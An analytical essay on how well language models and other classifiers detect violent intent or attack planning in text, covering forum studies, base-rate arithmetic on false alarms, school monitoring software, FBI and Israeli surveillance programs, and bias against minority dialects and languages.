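The first result is clearly right. Whether the second is right depends on whether the novel exists, which the model cannot check. If a policy exempts fiction, plotters can disguise their plans as fiction, but without that exemption the model would flag many novelists.

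The model does not flag the market message because the policy requires intent. Without that requirement, it would flag the message, but also many harmless ones, such as plans for phone-free lunches and surprise parties. Giving the model more context is a better solution than dropping the requirement. If it also received the month of messages about nails and timers, it would score the same sixteen words near ten, so how well it can judge this message depends mainly on how much of the writer's other correspondence it receives.

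An early test of the method used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on posts from an incel forum. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, had two people sort 3,028 posts into explicitly violent, implicitly violent and non-violent. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two people scored 0.69 with each other, while GPT-4 scored up to 0.54 with one and 0.62 with the other. The researchers used the same posts to improve their prompts and to measure the results, so the model's scores are probably slightly too high. Telling the model that the posts came from an incel forum helped a lot, and all the best prompts asked it to give reasons before classifying a post.

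To save money, the researchers sent GPT-4 many posts at once, and they found that the batch size affected its labels. Given the same posts and policy, it labelled 42% of posts violent in batches of ten but only 18% in batches of 200, and the share it called implicitly violent fell from 14% to 2%. The researchers settled on batches of 50, partly because that came closest to the proportions the two people had produced. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may be more consistent, but anyone using this method for police work would need to check for such effects.

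With that setting, about 16% of the posts analysed contained violent language. At that rate, the forum's 6.9 million posts would include about a million violent ones, so even a program that found every violent post would hardly narrow the search for an attacker.

*IYKYK* tested seven general models on a more basic skill, understanding the words. The models had to decide whether a given word belonged to the group's private vocabulary. The best model's F1 was 0.64 for Stormfront and 0.80 for Incels. The incel words were easier mainly because many share parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and the score fell to 0.71 when those words were removed. Full instructions, including the forum's name and examples, improved scores by about ten points over a bare definition. Adding sample posts raised sensitivity but lowered precision, perhaps because the prompt included the source of the posts, which made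 every word look suspicious.

The model defined 45% of the incel terms correctly when given only the word and a definition of private vocabulary, and 90% when given full instructions and ten posts that used the word. Its best result for Stormfront terms was lower, at 73.5%, probably because Stormfront members rely more on acronyms and symbols that context doesn't explain.

Some errors would matter a great deal to police. On incel forums, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014. One model translated it as extreme emotional distress or rage. Matter and colleagues had been more optimistic because GPT-4 seemed to handle incel slang well, but they didn't test its definitions separately. This slang also keeps changing, so a model's score from one year may not hold the next.

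A longer policy can help current models label text more consistently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions with detailed documents that rule on borderline cases. The one on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. They then measured how often pairs of models disagreed about the same real ChatGPT conversations. When judging whether a user intended harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per thousand with the short definition and 0.4 with the long one.

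Models also applied the long documents more consistently than people did. On 392 test conversations, three human annotators failed to reach a unanimous judgment about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models. The annotators tended to react to messages that looked alarming, such as death threats with no identifiable target, even though the policy told them not to flag such threats. The rant is similar to those messages.

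Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells tools for this purpose. They tested harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, but not violence or extremism. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are accurate, because three models can all be wrong in the same way.

### Fiction, irony, quotation, news and counter-speech

Violent words are common in harmless text, and a good deal of the remaining error comes from five kinds of it.

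Fiction is the best-documented source of error. When GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model Berlin and Swanda tested from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano flagged more in 93% of cases. It matched harmful keywords without applying the exceptions that followed them, and it treated the names of fictional characters as real targets. Larger models did much better. But when the three strongest models still disagreed with one another, the largest group of cases involved roleplay aimed at real people, where fiction and harassment overlap. A company that scans millions of chats has a financial reason to use the cheapest model it can, and on this evidence that model is the most likely to flag fiction writers.

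Recognizing irony requires knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Incel and far-right forums are full of jokes about violence, only some of which are meant as jokes. Matter and colleagues included sarcasm in implicit violence, the category in which GPT-4's labels changed most with batch size. In *IYKYK*, more context made no difference for "Apache," a transphobic meme in which someone claims to identify as an attack helicopter, because all ten sample posts were about actual helicopters.

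Quotations and news reports are hard to classify because the harmful words are someone else's. A historian may quote a manifesto, and a reporter may repeat a threat. Berlin and Swanda ask separately whether the user is trying to cause harm and whether the conversation contains harmful material. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise an abusive forum thread, only the second answer is yes. For detecting attack planning, this is a clear improvement on a single label, because only the first question is about the user. Models still disagreed in some cases, and in more than twenty of them a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use.

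Counter-speech argues against extremism, which is hard to do without mentioning it, so a model can mistake it for extremism. GPT-5.4 Nano labelled discussions of stereotypes as hate speech and people who bait scammers as helping criminals. Lane and colleagues sensibly included Muslim campaigners against violence in their data so that the program wouldn't learn to flag anyone who mentioned Islam.

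Better models should keep reducing these errors, but some will remain. When Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the cases on which the strongest models still disagreed, most were ambiguous. Each model had cited a real clause of the policy, and a person could settle the matter only by using "an external prior about how suspicious to be of the user". The novelist's question presents the same problem, and better reading comprehension will not remove it.

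### Tests of recent models on violent intent

The closest 2026 test to the real task comes from a study of chatbot users who had become delusional. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages between 19 people and their chatbots. They wrote a codebook of 28 behaviours, with examples of what did and didn't count. One behaviour was a user expressing thoughts, desires or plans to harm others. Gemini 3 Flash applied the codebook, scoring each message from 0 to 10 with the three previous messages as context.

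To limit false flags, the researchers required a score of at least nine for the most serious behaviours. Gemini flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all of them and upheld 82, a precision of 62%. For suicidal thoughts, they upheld 69 of 81, or 85%. The researchers went through many rounds of revision to help the model tell roleplay from sincere statements, but it still had trouble doing so.

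A recent model, given a carefully written policy and a strict cut-off, was wrong in nearly two in five of the cases it flagged for violent thoughts. The users in the study were far more troubled than the general public, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary population. The model's sensitivity is unknown because the researchers didn't read all the messages Gemini left unflagged. The result may also understate what the technology can do, since they used a fast, inexpensive model with its reasoning turned off.

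The 82 upheld messages were not all plans, because the researchers counted a passing wish to hurt somebody the same as a detailed plan. They scored the model on what each message expressed, not on what the user later did.

Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested how six chatbots responded to twelve threats to harm others. Licensed therapists wrote the threats to be unambiguous, so the test leaves out the ambiguous cases, which matter most here. *Opir* (2026), a safety classifier, has a label for attack planning that is separate from its labels for praising terrorists, recruiting for them and spreading propaganda. That is the right distinction, but someone still has to decide which texts belong under each label.

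None of these tests uses real plots, and there seems to be no 2026 research paper that does. Police forces or AI companies may have run such a test privately.

### What counts as the right answer

Nearly all these studies treat human judgments of the text as the correct answers. Lane and colleagues used three raters from the same team, who judged the quotations without knowing who had said them. *IYKYK* asked sociologists who study these groups, one for each forum, whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. This is a sensible test of vocabulary, but a perfect score would show only that the program was very good at recognising members.

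If the labellers on such a test saw the market message without context, they would presumably mark it harmless. The test would then count a program's flag on it as an error, even if a bomb went off at the market on Saturday the 14th.

Checking a model's accuracy against what people later did is much harder, because there are few attackers and the records are poor. Brown and colleagues used convictions, and their scores were far lower than most of those above. Among these studies, only the work on identity fusion also attempts this, using an attacker's known violence as part of the basis for the label.

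Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, reasoned that someone who feels at one with a group will write about "I" and "we" almost interchangeably. Their program covers up every "I" in a text and uses a language model to estimate how likely words for the group would be in its place. It then covers up the words for the group and estimates the likelihood of "I". It combines the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. A similar step checks whether family words such as "brother" would fit in place of the group's name.

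The researchers trained the full system on texts by 871 Americans who wrote for a few minutes about their country, religion or university and answered a questionnaire about fusion. They used the writers' own questionnaire answers as the correct labels, which is better than relying on a stranger's guess. The system sorted people into low, medium and high fusion with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for always choosing the most common category.

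They then applied it to violence, using fifteen manifestos that earlier researchers had classed as violent and self-sacrificing, ideologically extreme, or moderate. They cut these into passages of about 300 words and used the program to predict which group each passage came from. It reached an F1 of 0.62, which the paper presents as an improvement of more than 240% over the Violence Risk Index without its manual filtering, which scored 0.18. When the researchers retrained that index on the same passages, without their own measures, it scored 0.53, so the new measures improved the result by about a sixth.

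Even the 0.62 is a doubtful measure of how well the program finds violent people. Passages from the same manifesto could appear in both the training and the test data, so the program may have learned to recognise fifteen documents. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that an author's style may have carried over from the training data to the test data, but argue that splitting the data this way is realistic for analysing partial samples. Police, however, would want to use the program on people whose writing it had never seen. For that reason, Brown and colleagues kept all of each person's posts in either the training or the test data.

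When Wright and colleagues tested the score on new people in a 2026 follow-up study, they also found that the program could not use very short answers, such as "no". They therefore set minimum lengths, and the scores matched the questionnaires better as the minimum rose. In the attackers' manifestos, they also found that the most fused passages by ideologues used more family language, while writers with a personal grievance tended to describe the group in terms of themselves.

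Manifestos are long and use "I" and "we" often. The market message has sixteen words and contains neither pronoun, so the part of the program that measures fusion would have nothing to mask.

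## How many false alarms does a search for rare attackers raise?

If a program searches a whole country for the few people who will carry out a terrorist attack that year, almost everyone it flags will be harmless, even if it makes far fewer mistakes than the programs researchers have tested so far. The share of correct flags rises greatly when the search covers a smaller, riskier group or looks for more than attacks. Field records are scarce, and the most useful ones come from American school districts, the FBI and Israel's security agency.

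### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign is the share of everyone searched whom the program correctly flags. The part after it adds the share who are harmless but flagged by mistake. With the figures from the earlier table of 1,000 messages (90%, 2% and 5%), the formula gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%, as before.

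*The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) puts the number of new jihadist attackers in the West at about three per 100 million people a year. Sageman, a former CIA officer, had earlier counted 66 plots with 220 perpetrators over about ten years, according to The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017), an article on his book of that name. That is 22 people a year in a population of about 700 million. He excluded people who only gave money and plots set up by undercover agents.

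At that rate, a country of 330 million would have about ten new attackers a year. A program with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 330,000 other people, so about one flag in 37,000 would be correct.

The false-alarm rate assumed above is optimistic. Brown and colleagues' best model wrongly flagged about 7% of the batches of posts by unconvicted extremists, which is seventy times that rate. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic, because most of the plotters Rose and Morrison studied never shared details of the plan online. *Early Warning?* (Pelzer, 2020) describes a German project that reviewed the case files of 72 convicted jihadists and found that only a few contained anything the person had written online.

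Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would hardly help, because the system would catch ten attackers instead of nine and still raise 330,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 37 million. To check that rate, a developer would need a test set of several hundred million harmless people, and would still expect only a handful of errors.

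Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag raises the odds that somebody is an attacker. Here it is 900, so a flag raises those odds from about one in 33 million to about one in 37,000. Even after a flag this informative, the person is still almost certainly innocent.

The result depends on the assumptions, and other writers have chosen different ones. Wainer and Savage imagine 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people and a detector that is 99% accurate. The detector finds 2,970 of the terrorists and wrongly flags almost three million other people, so about one report in a thousand is right. With ten times as many terrorists, about one in a hundred would be right. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviews the literature on anti-terror algorithms and arrives at the ratio in his title as a possible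 outcome. He also argues that these algorithms learn from results they helped to produce, so their mistakes can reinforce each other.

Sageman's count also stops in 2012, before the Islamic State's wave of attacks in Europe, and covers only jihadists. But even if the true rate for all kinds of terrorism were ten times higher, the same program would find 89 attackers, and one flag in 3,700 would be correct.

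In all of these examples, each person gets one verdict a year. A program that judges messages one at a time has many more chances to be wrong. If errors were independent, someone who writes 1,000 messages a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice the errors would fall mostly on certain people, such as a crime novelist who might be flagged every week, and some people would never be flagged.

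### Reading the same text twice

The next step would be to check the 330,000 flags again. Suppose a second review keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. About eight attackers would remain among 3,300 harmless people, so about one flag in 400 would be correct. A third review with the same rates would leave seven attackers and 33 harmless people, and a fourth would leave six or seven attackers and probably nobody else.

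The second reviewer's 1% false alarm rate is for ordinary harmless text. It doesn't apply to the 330,000 people whose harmless messages already looked like planning to the first reader, such as novelists, people making jokes and people arranging a phone-free lunch. Whatever fooled the first reader will often fool the next one, so running four cheap programs in a row would not solve the problem.

Researchers have measured this overlap for language models that judge the same material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Using models from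 different families or wording the prompts differently did not remove the shared errors. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. These studies tested general tasks rather than threat detection, so the exact numbers won't carry over.

A human reviewer reads the same text as the model, so their mistakes will differ only somewhat. If the second review upheld 30% of the false flags rather than 1%, 99,000 harmless people would remain flagged along with the eight attackers.

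A second check helps much more if it adds something new, such as the writer's earlier messages, a recent gun purchase or a conversation with a relative. But to get that information, the police have to look further into people's lives 330,000 times, and almost all of those people are innocent.

### Searching a smaller group

People who defend these searches have a reasonable answer. They say police want to find foiled plots, threats against a former partner and teenagers thinking of suicide, as well as completed attacks. They add that police usually start with people who already give some cause for concern, and that a flag only leads someone to take a look and doesn't put anybody in prison.

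Starting with a smaller group does the most to raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose ten of a forum's 10,000 users will carry out attacks. A program with the same 90% sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times higher than before, would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 other users. About 8% of its flags would be correct, roughly 3,000 times the share in the national search. That is too low for a conviction, but an analyst could reasonably be asked to review 109 accounts.

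The table compares this with the national search, a national search for a much broader target (one person in 100,000), and a search of the same forum with error rates like those of Brown and colleagues' model.

| Search | Real cases | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 330 million people, Sageman's rate | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 330,000 | 0.003% |
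| 330 million people, broader target | 3,300 | 90% | 0.1% | 2,970 | 330,000 | 0.9% |
| Forum of 10,000 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Forum of 10,000, error rates like Brown and colleagues' | 10 | 33% | 7% | 3 | 700 | 0.5% |

The last row is a rough estimate because Brown and colleagues scored batches of ten posts rather than people. Still, it is the only row whose error rates come from a real test.

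One attacker in 1,000 is a plausible figure for a group that the police have already picked out. MI5, the British security service, reported in *Publication of David Anderson QC's report on the terrorist attacks* (2017) that it had more than 3,000 people under active investigation and more than 20,000 whom it had investigated before. MI5 and the police had stopped 22 plots in four years. If each plot involved about three people, as in Sageman's count, and all the plotters came from these two groups, about one person in 1,250 was plotting in a given year. The proportion is probably lower on an open forum, since most of its users have never done anything to interest the police.

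Researchers' samples usually contain a much higher share of attackers than either. Wolfowicz and colleagues compared the Facebook activity of 48 Palestinian attackers with that of twice as many non-violent radicals, so one person in three was an attacker. That is a sensible way to find out what distinguishes the groups, but it makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. If a program had 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, 82% of its flags would be correct in that sample, compared with less than 1% on the forum.

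### How common the warning signs are

Police can also narrow a search by looking only at people who show known warning signs. This works only if the signs are rare among people who are not attackers, and until recently nobody had checked whether they are.

In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked 2,108 ordinary adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe about the traits and behaviours that researchers had used to describe 125 lone-actor terrorists. About 700 people answered the sensitive questions directly. Others saw lists of statements and said only how many applied to them, so that nobody could tell which ones did. This second method was supposed to produce more honest answers, but it gave impossible results, including an estimate that minus 40% of people had dealt with extremists online, so the researchers used the direct answers.

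| Sign | Share of ordinary adults |
| --- | --- |
| Had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% |
| Had expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% |
| Had interacted with extremists online | 10.9% |
| Had met members of an extremist group face to face | 7.2% |
| Had searched online for extremist material | 7.1% |
| Held extremist views | 4.3% |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% |

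These figures limit how much any one sign can help the police. Even if every attacker had expressed a desire to hurt others, that sign would raise the odds that someone is an attacker by a factor of about eight at most, because 12.8% of ordinary people have expressed one too. Searching for extremist material would raise the odds by a factor of at most 14, and access to a stockpile of weapons by at most 30. If every attacker showed all three signs and the signs were unrelated among everyone else, the combined factor would be about 3,300. At Sageman's rate, about one in 10,000 of the people who showed all three would be an attacker. The real share would be lower, because people who search for extremist material are presumably more likely than others to show the other signs as well.

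On average, the terrorists had more of the sensitive signs than the public, including contact with extremism, and they more often had criminal convictions and a diagnosed mental disorder. Leiden University describes another comparison in which radicalised people had mental illness about as often as everybody else. The public reported more stress, with an average of 5.3 difficult situations in the past year, such as money problems or a broken promise, against 3.2 for the terrorists before their attacks. That gap is partly due to the terrorists' data, which came mostly from press and court records, because journalists seldom report details such as broken promises. The survey sample was also a paid online panel aged 18 to 50, so the percentages are approximate. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

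A program can also rank people instead of flagging them, so that an expert can start at the top and read as far as time allows. Neuman, Assaf and colleagues (2015), in *Profiling School Shooters*, mixed the writings of six school shooters with the blogs of 6,056 young men. Their program compared the most frequent words in each text with lists of words for thirteen traits, including narcissism, humiliation and revenge. When they averaged the results of three statistical methods, all six shooters ranked in the top 210. An expert would have had to read only about 3% of the texts to find all six, but 204 of those 210 texts would have been by other men.

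That is a useful reduction, but the test was easy in one respect. The shooters' texts included a manifesto and suicide notes, while the comparison texts were ordinary blogs, so the program may partly have been recognising the type of document. The ranking was also unstable, as one method put the shooter from Rio de Janeiro second and another put him 184th. If an expert had to read the top 3.5% of a million young men's writings, that would mean reading the work of about 35,000 men, far fewer than 1,000 of whom would be future shooters. The researchers say the share of false alarms is unknown.

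### What each flag costs

A flag may well only start a review, but someone has to do that review. Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, explains why the same approach works for credit card fraud. About 1% of cards in the US are stolen and misused each year, the patterns are well known, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. At that base rate, a program that catches 90% of misused cards and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be right in nearly half of its flags. Searching for attackers is harder because they are rare and a phone call seldom settles whether a flag is correct.

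Pelzer argues that an analyst usually can't tell from a post whether the writer means it, so each flag requires an inquiry in "real life". He expects that automatically monitoring social media would create hundreds of investigations every day. The national example produces about 900 flags a day. If an analyst could dismiss each one in ten minutes, thirty full-time staff could handle them. If each one took two police officers a full day, the work would require about 3,000 officers, who would find at most nine attackers.

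Reviewing flags can be worthwhile even when nearly all of them are false, if each review is cheap enough. Suppose that stopping an attacker saves two lives, each valued at $10 million, which is in the range American regulators use. With one real case in 37,000 flags, reviewing a flag is worth about $540 on average. That would easily cover an hour of an analyst's time, but not the two officers.

But the $540 figure holds only if the analyst recognises the one real file among 37,000 and the police can then do something about it. Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari before his attack but let him keep his gun. The tools that professionals use to judge whether a person is dangerous have also had little testing. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) searched 10,859 records and found only 20 eligible studies of the tools for violent extremism. The calculation also leaves out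 the harm to the other 36,999 people. Sageman thinks this harm is serious, and lists harassment, persecution and even prosecution of sympathisers who would never have become violent.

The 90% program also misses one attacker in ten, and the second review misses about one more. Analysts working through hundreds of thousands of false alarms have less time for good leads, which Munk calls the opportunity cost of errors. Agencies still have a strong reason to follow every lead, because people will blame them for a lead they ignored and hardly ever for the ones they wasted time on. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the political scientist John Mueller says that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI's director ordered staff to follow up every terrorism lead instead of weeding out the worst ones, as they had before. He puts the number of terrorists found at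 well under a thousand, including people who only wanted to go abroad to fight.

The easiest way to improve precision is to broaden the target, as the second row of the first table shows. If the search also covers threats, abuse and suicide risk, many more of its flags will be correct. But people then cite the higher precision to support a search for attackers, even though most of the correct flags concern something else.

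### What school software finds

Neuman and colleagues imagined that parents might one day let a school scan their teenagers' social media. Schools have since begun scanning school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to look for signs that pupils may hurt themselves or others.

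The companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so Lurye used public records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class for nudity, and the students had to show the originals to prove there was none.

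The two-thirds error rate is apparently the rate after a person has reviewed the alerts. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before the school hears about it. A lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do the checking.

A precision of about one-third is far higher than any in the table above, mainly because the software has such a broad target. It looks for self-harm, bullying and nudity as well as violence, and the alerts that officials took seriously could concern any of these. Nobody has published how many of the 1,200 alerts concerned a planned attack, or how many pupils in trouble the software missed. School officials in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". The students who sued call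 it a dragnet, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

The most informative figure comes from Vancouver, Washington, because it counts pupils rather than alerts. Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a repost of another newspaper investigation, reports that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils there in one year. That is about 10% of the district, while the imaginary program above wrongly flagged 0.1%. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics the figure was about one in four, perhaps because its pupils write more fiction. One of them had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene, and the invented novelist faced a similar risk. A counsellor at another school in the district saw some good in such alerts because they let her meet pupils she didn't know.

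The response to an alert varies a great deal. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote in a school chat that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court gave her eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and twenty days at an alternative school. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the review in this case came after the arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

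Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to a child being hospitalized involuntarily for a mental health evaluation. Some of those children may have been in danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

Platforms have published even less. No platform or AI company seems to have published an audited figure for how many of its reports to the police concerned a real plan. Lurye describes another Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

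### What the FBI's leads turned into

The best official U.S. numbers come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026) found that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024, about 18,000 a year. An assessment is a preliminary inquiry for which agents need an authorized purpose but no particular facts pointing to a crime. Agents use two types of assessment to follow up possible crimes and threats, and about 14% of these assessments became investigations.

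That 14% covers all kinds of crime and includes leads from neighbours and other agencies as well as from software. An investigation may also find nothing, so the share that involved a real attack plan must be much lower. But many of the leads came from people, who usually know something about whoever they are reporting.

Leads from bulk surveillance did much worse. After September 11, the National Security Agency's Stellar Wind program collected data on Americans' calls and emails without warrants and passed tips to the FBI. Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless* (2015) quotes an account of the FBI's own review, which found that 1.2% of a sample of tips from 2001 to 2004 had made a significant contribution. That could mean identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant. A later review of leads from the wiretapping part of the program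 found that none had been useful. FBI officials still called the program useful, according to GantNews. The inspector general's report, quoted in emptywheel's *Did FBI Stall an IG Review of Innocent Americans*, says that many of the people the FBI assessed had no connection to terrorism, and that the FBI kept a good deal of personal information about them. These results are weak evidence of how well a language model would do, because the technology is more than twenty years old and much of it looked at who was in contact with whom rather than at what they wrote.

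### Israel's search for lone attackers

The closest thing to a field trial of a search like the forum example took place in the occupied Palestinian territories. After a wave of stabbings and other attacks by individuals began in October 2015, the Israeli Security Agency built a program to find such attackers before they acted. *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (Ramati, 2025) uses interviews with two retired agents, published accounts and court files to reconstruct how the program worked.

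The conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The agency narrowed the population to roughly 200,000 people, mostly by choosing men aged 16 to 25 who used social media and belonged to no organisation. In three months it collected data on more than 100 recent attackers to train the program on. Attackers were therefore tens of thousands of times more common than in Sageman's figures. The agency could also combine Facebook posts with phone data, locations and checkpoint records, which few democracies could legally collect in bulk.

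The program gave people a score, and agents reviewed those with the highest scores. One agent recalled that at first the program produced dozens of alerts a day, most of them irrelevant. He said the results became more relevant with time, but the program kept producing about twenty names a day whether the situation was tense or calm. One would expect this from a system that ranks people, because some people always have the highest scores.

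Agents phoned most of the people they took seriously to say that the agency was watching them. Of about 2,000 people identified, they had roughly 5% arrested and charged, generally for incitement over Facebook posts. Ramati found 104 indictments that he attributes to the program, none of which mentioned a weapon, farewell letter, witness or confession that pointed to a planned attack. He finds the lack of confessions especially striking because the agency obtains them in about 97% of its investigations.

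Ramati has represented Palestinians in the military courts for years, but he had to infer which indictments came from the program, using signs such as few followers and an arrest soon after the last post. The most serious cases may also be missing, because the agency can detain people without charge and those files are secret. Court files also wouldn't show cases in which a phone call persuaded someone to give up an attack.

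The agency's head at the time said that the program had helped to prevent hundreds of attacks. Ramati doubts that anyone could know this, and the monthly totals don't show whether it is true. Attacks of all kinds had already fallen from 601 in October 2015 to 237 in December, before the program started in mid-January. Ramati found no statistically significant difference between the periods before and after it started.

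Another possible explanation for the missing evidence is that the program found attackers before they had decided to attack. Sason Elia, who ran the agency's information technology division, made a similar claim when he told an interviewer that from 70 Facebook likes, "I know more about you than you know about yourself". A search of the suspect's home would find nothing whether he is right or wrong, so it could not test his claim.

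## Are members of minority communities flagged in error more often?

The Israeli Security Agency searched only Palestinians, so everyone its program flagged in error was Palestinian. Most searches cover a mixed population, where one group can be flagged in error more often than others for four reasons. The people who labelled the training data may have misread that group's ordinary speech. The program may perform worse in that group's language or dialect. The official lists of terrorist organisations that many filters follow may name more groups of one ideology than of others. And the authorities may watch one community more closely, which produces more false flags there even if the program makes mistakes at the same rate for everybody.

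All four have happened in practice, mostly in tools that look for hate speech or extremist content. No one has published measurements for software that looks for attack plans.

### Labels, names and dialect

A classifier learns the mistakes of the people who label its training data. The best-known example involves African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on tweets that people had labelled harmless, offensive or hateful, and used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white users. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it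 was probably in, so some of the error came from people who hadn't recognised the dialect.

A language model that applies a written policy doesn't need labelled examples, but it has learned associations from its training text. *Large language models associate Muslims with violence* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-3 continued a sentence about two Muslims walking into somewhere, 66 of 100 continuations involved violence, far more than for other religious groups. Developers then trained models to avoid this, with partial success. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on a successor, InstructGPT, and found few violent continuations. But when they used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslims", the rate rose several-fold. This is a problem for detectors because messages contain names much more often than they state anyone's religion.

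Language models show a similar pattern with dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models, including GPT-4, statements by an imaginary defendant in either African American English or standard English. The models convicted 69% of the African American English speakers and 62% of the others. Training had reduced the models' openly racist statements but not this dialect bias. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of the gap in current models is an open question. These tests also involved writing and judging, not detecting threats.

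Models can also mistake talk about prejudice for prejudice. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve English datasets into 46,781 texts, about 70% of which contained bias against some group. One harmless text is a complaint that people think every black person is a criminal. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model given ten similar examples, flagged 56% of the harmless texts. The most cautious of the specially trained classifiers flagged 20%. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to filter chatbot conversations, flagged 19% but missed more than a third of the biased texts.

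The models also wrongly flagged texts as biased against some kinds of groups far more often than others. For two smaller general models given no examples, the gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates was about 42 percentage points. Special training cut this gap to about three points, but a gap of about 20 points remained in the share of biased texts that the classifiers missed.

These results concern the group a text is about, not the group its writer belongs to, so they can't show whether black or Muslim writers are falsely flagged more often. But people who complain about prejudice are often its targets, so a filter that flags their complaints would presumably affect them most. The models date from 2024, and newer ones should make fewer of these mistakes.

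### Arabic, Hebrew and official lists

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR. In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software had also flagged potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Another was that Arabic posts did not always go to reviewers who knew the right dialect.

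BSR found no sign that Meta intended any of this. The published review gives no error rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Poor coverage of a language can also make moderators less likely to remove its speakers' posts. Because Meta had no Hebrew classifier, it was less likely to remove posts inciting violence in Hebrew, and the people those posts endangered were often Arabs.

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a mistranslated Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer and wished people good morning in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

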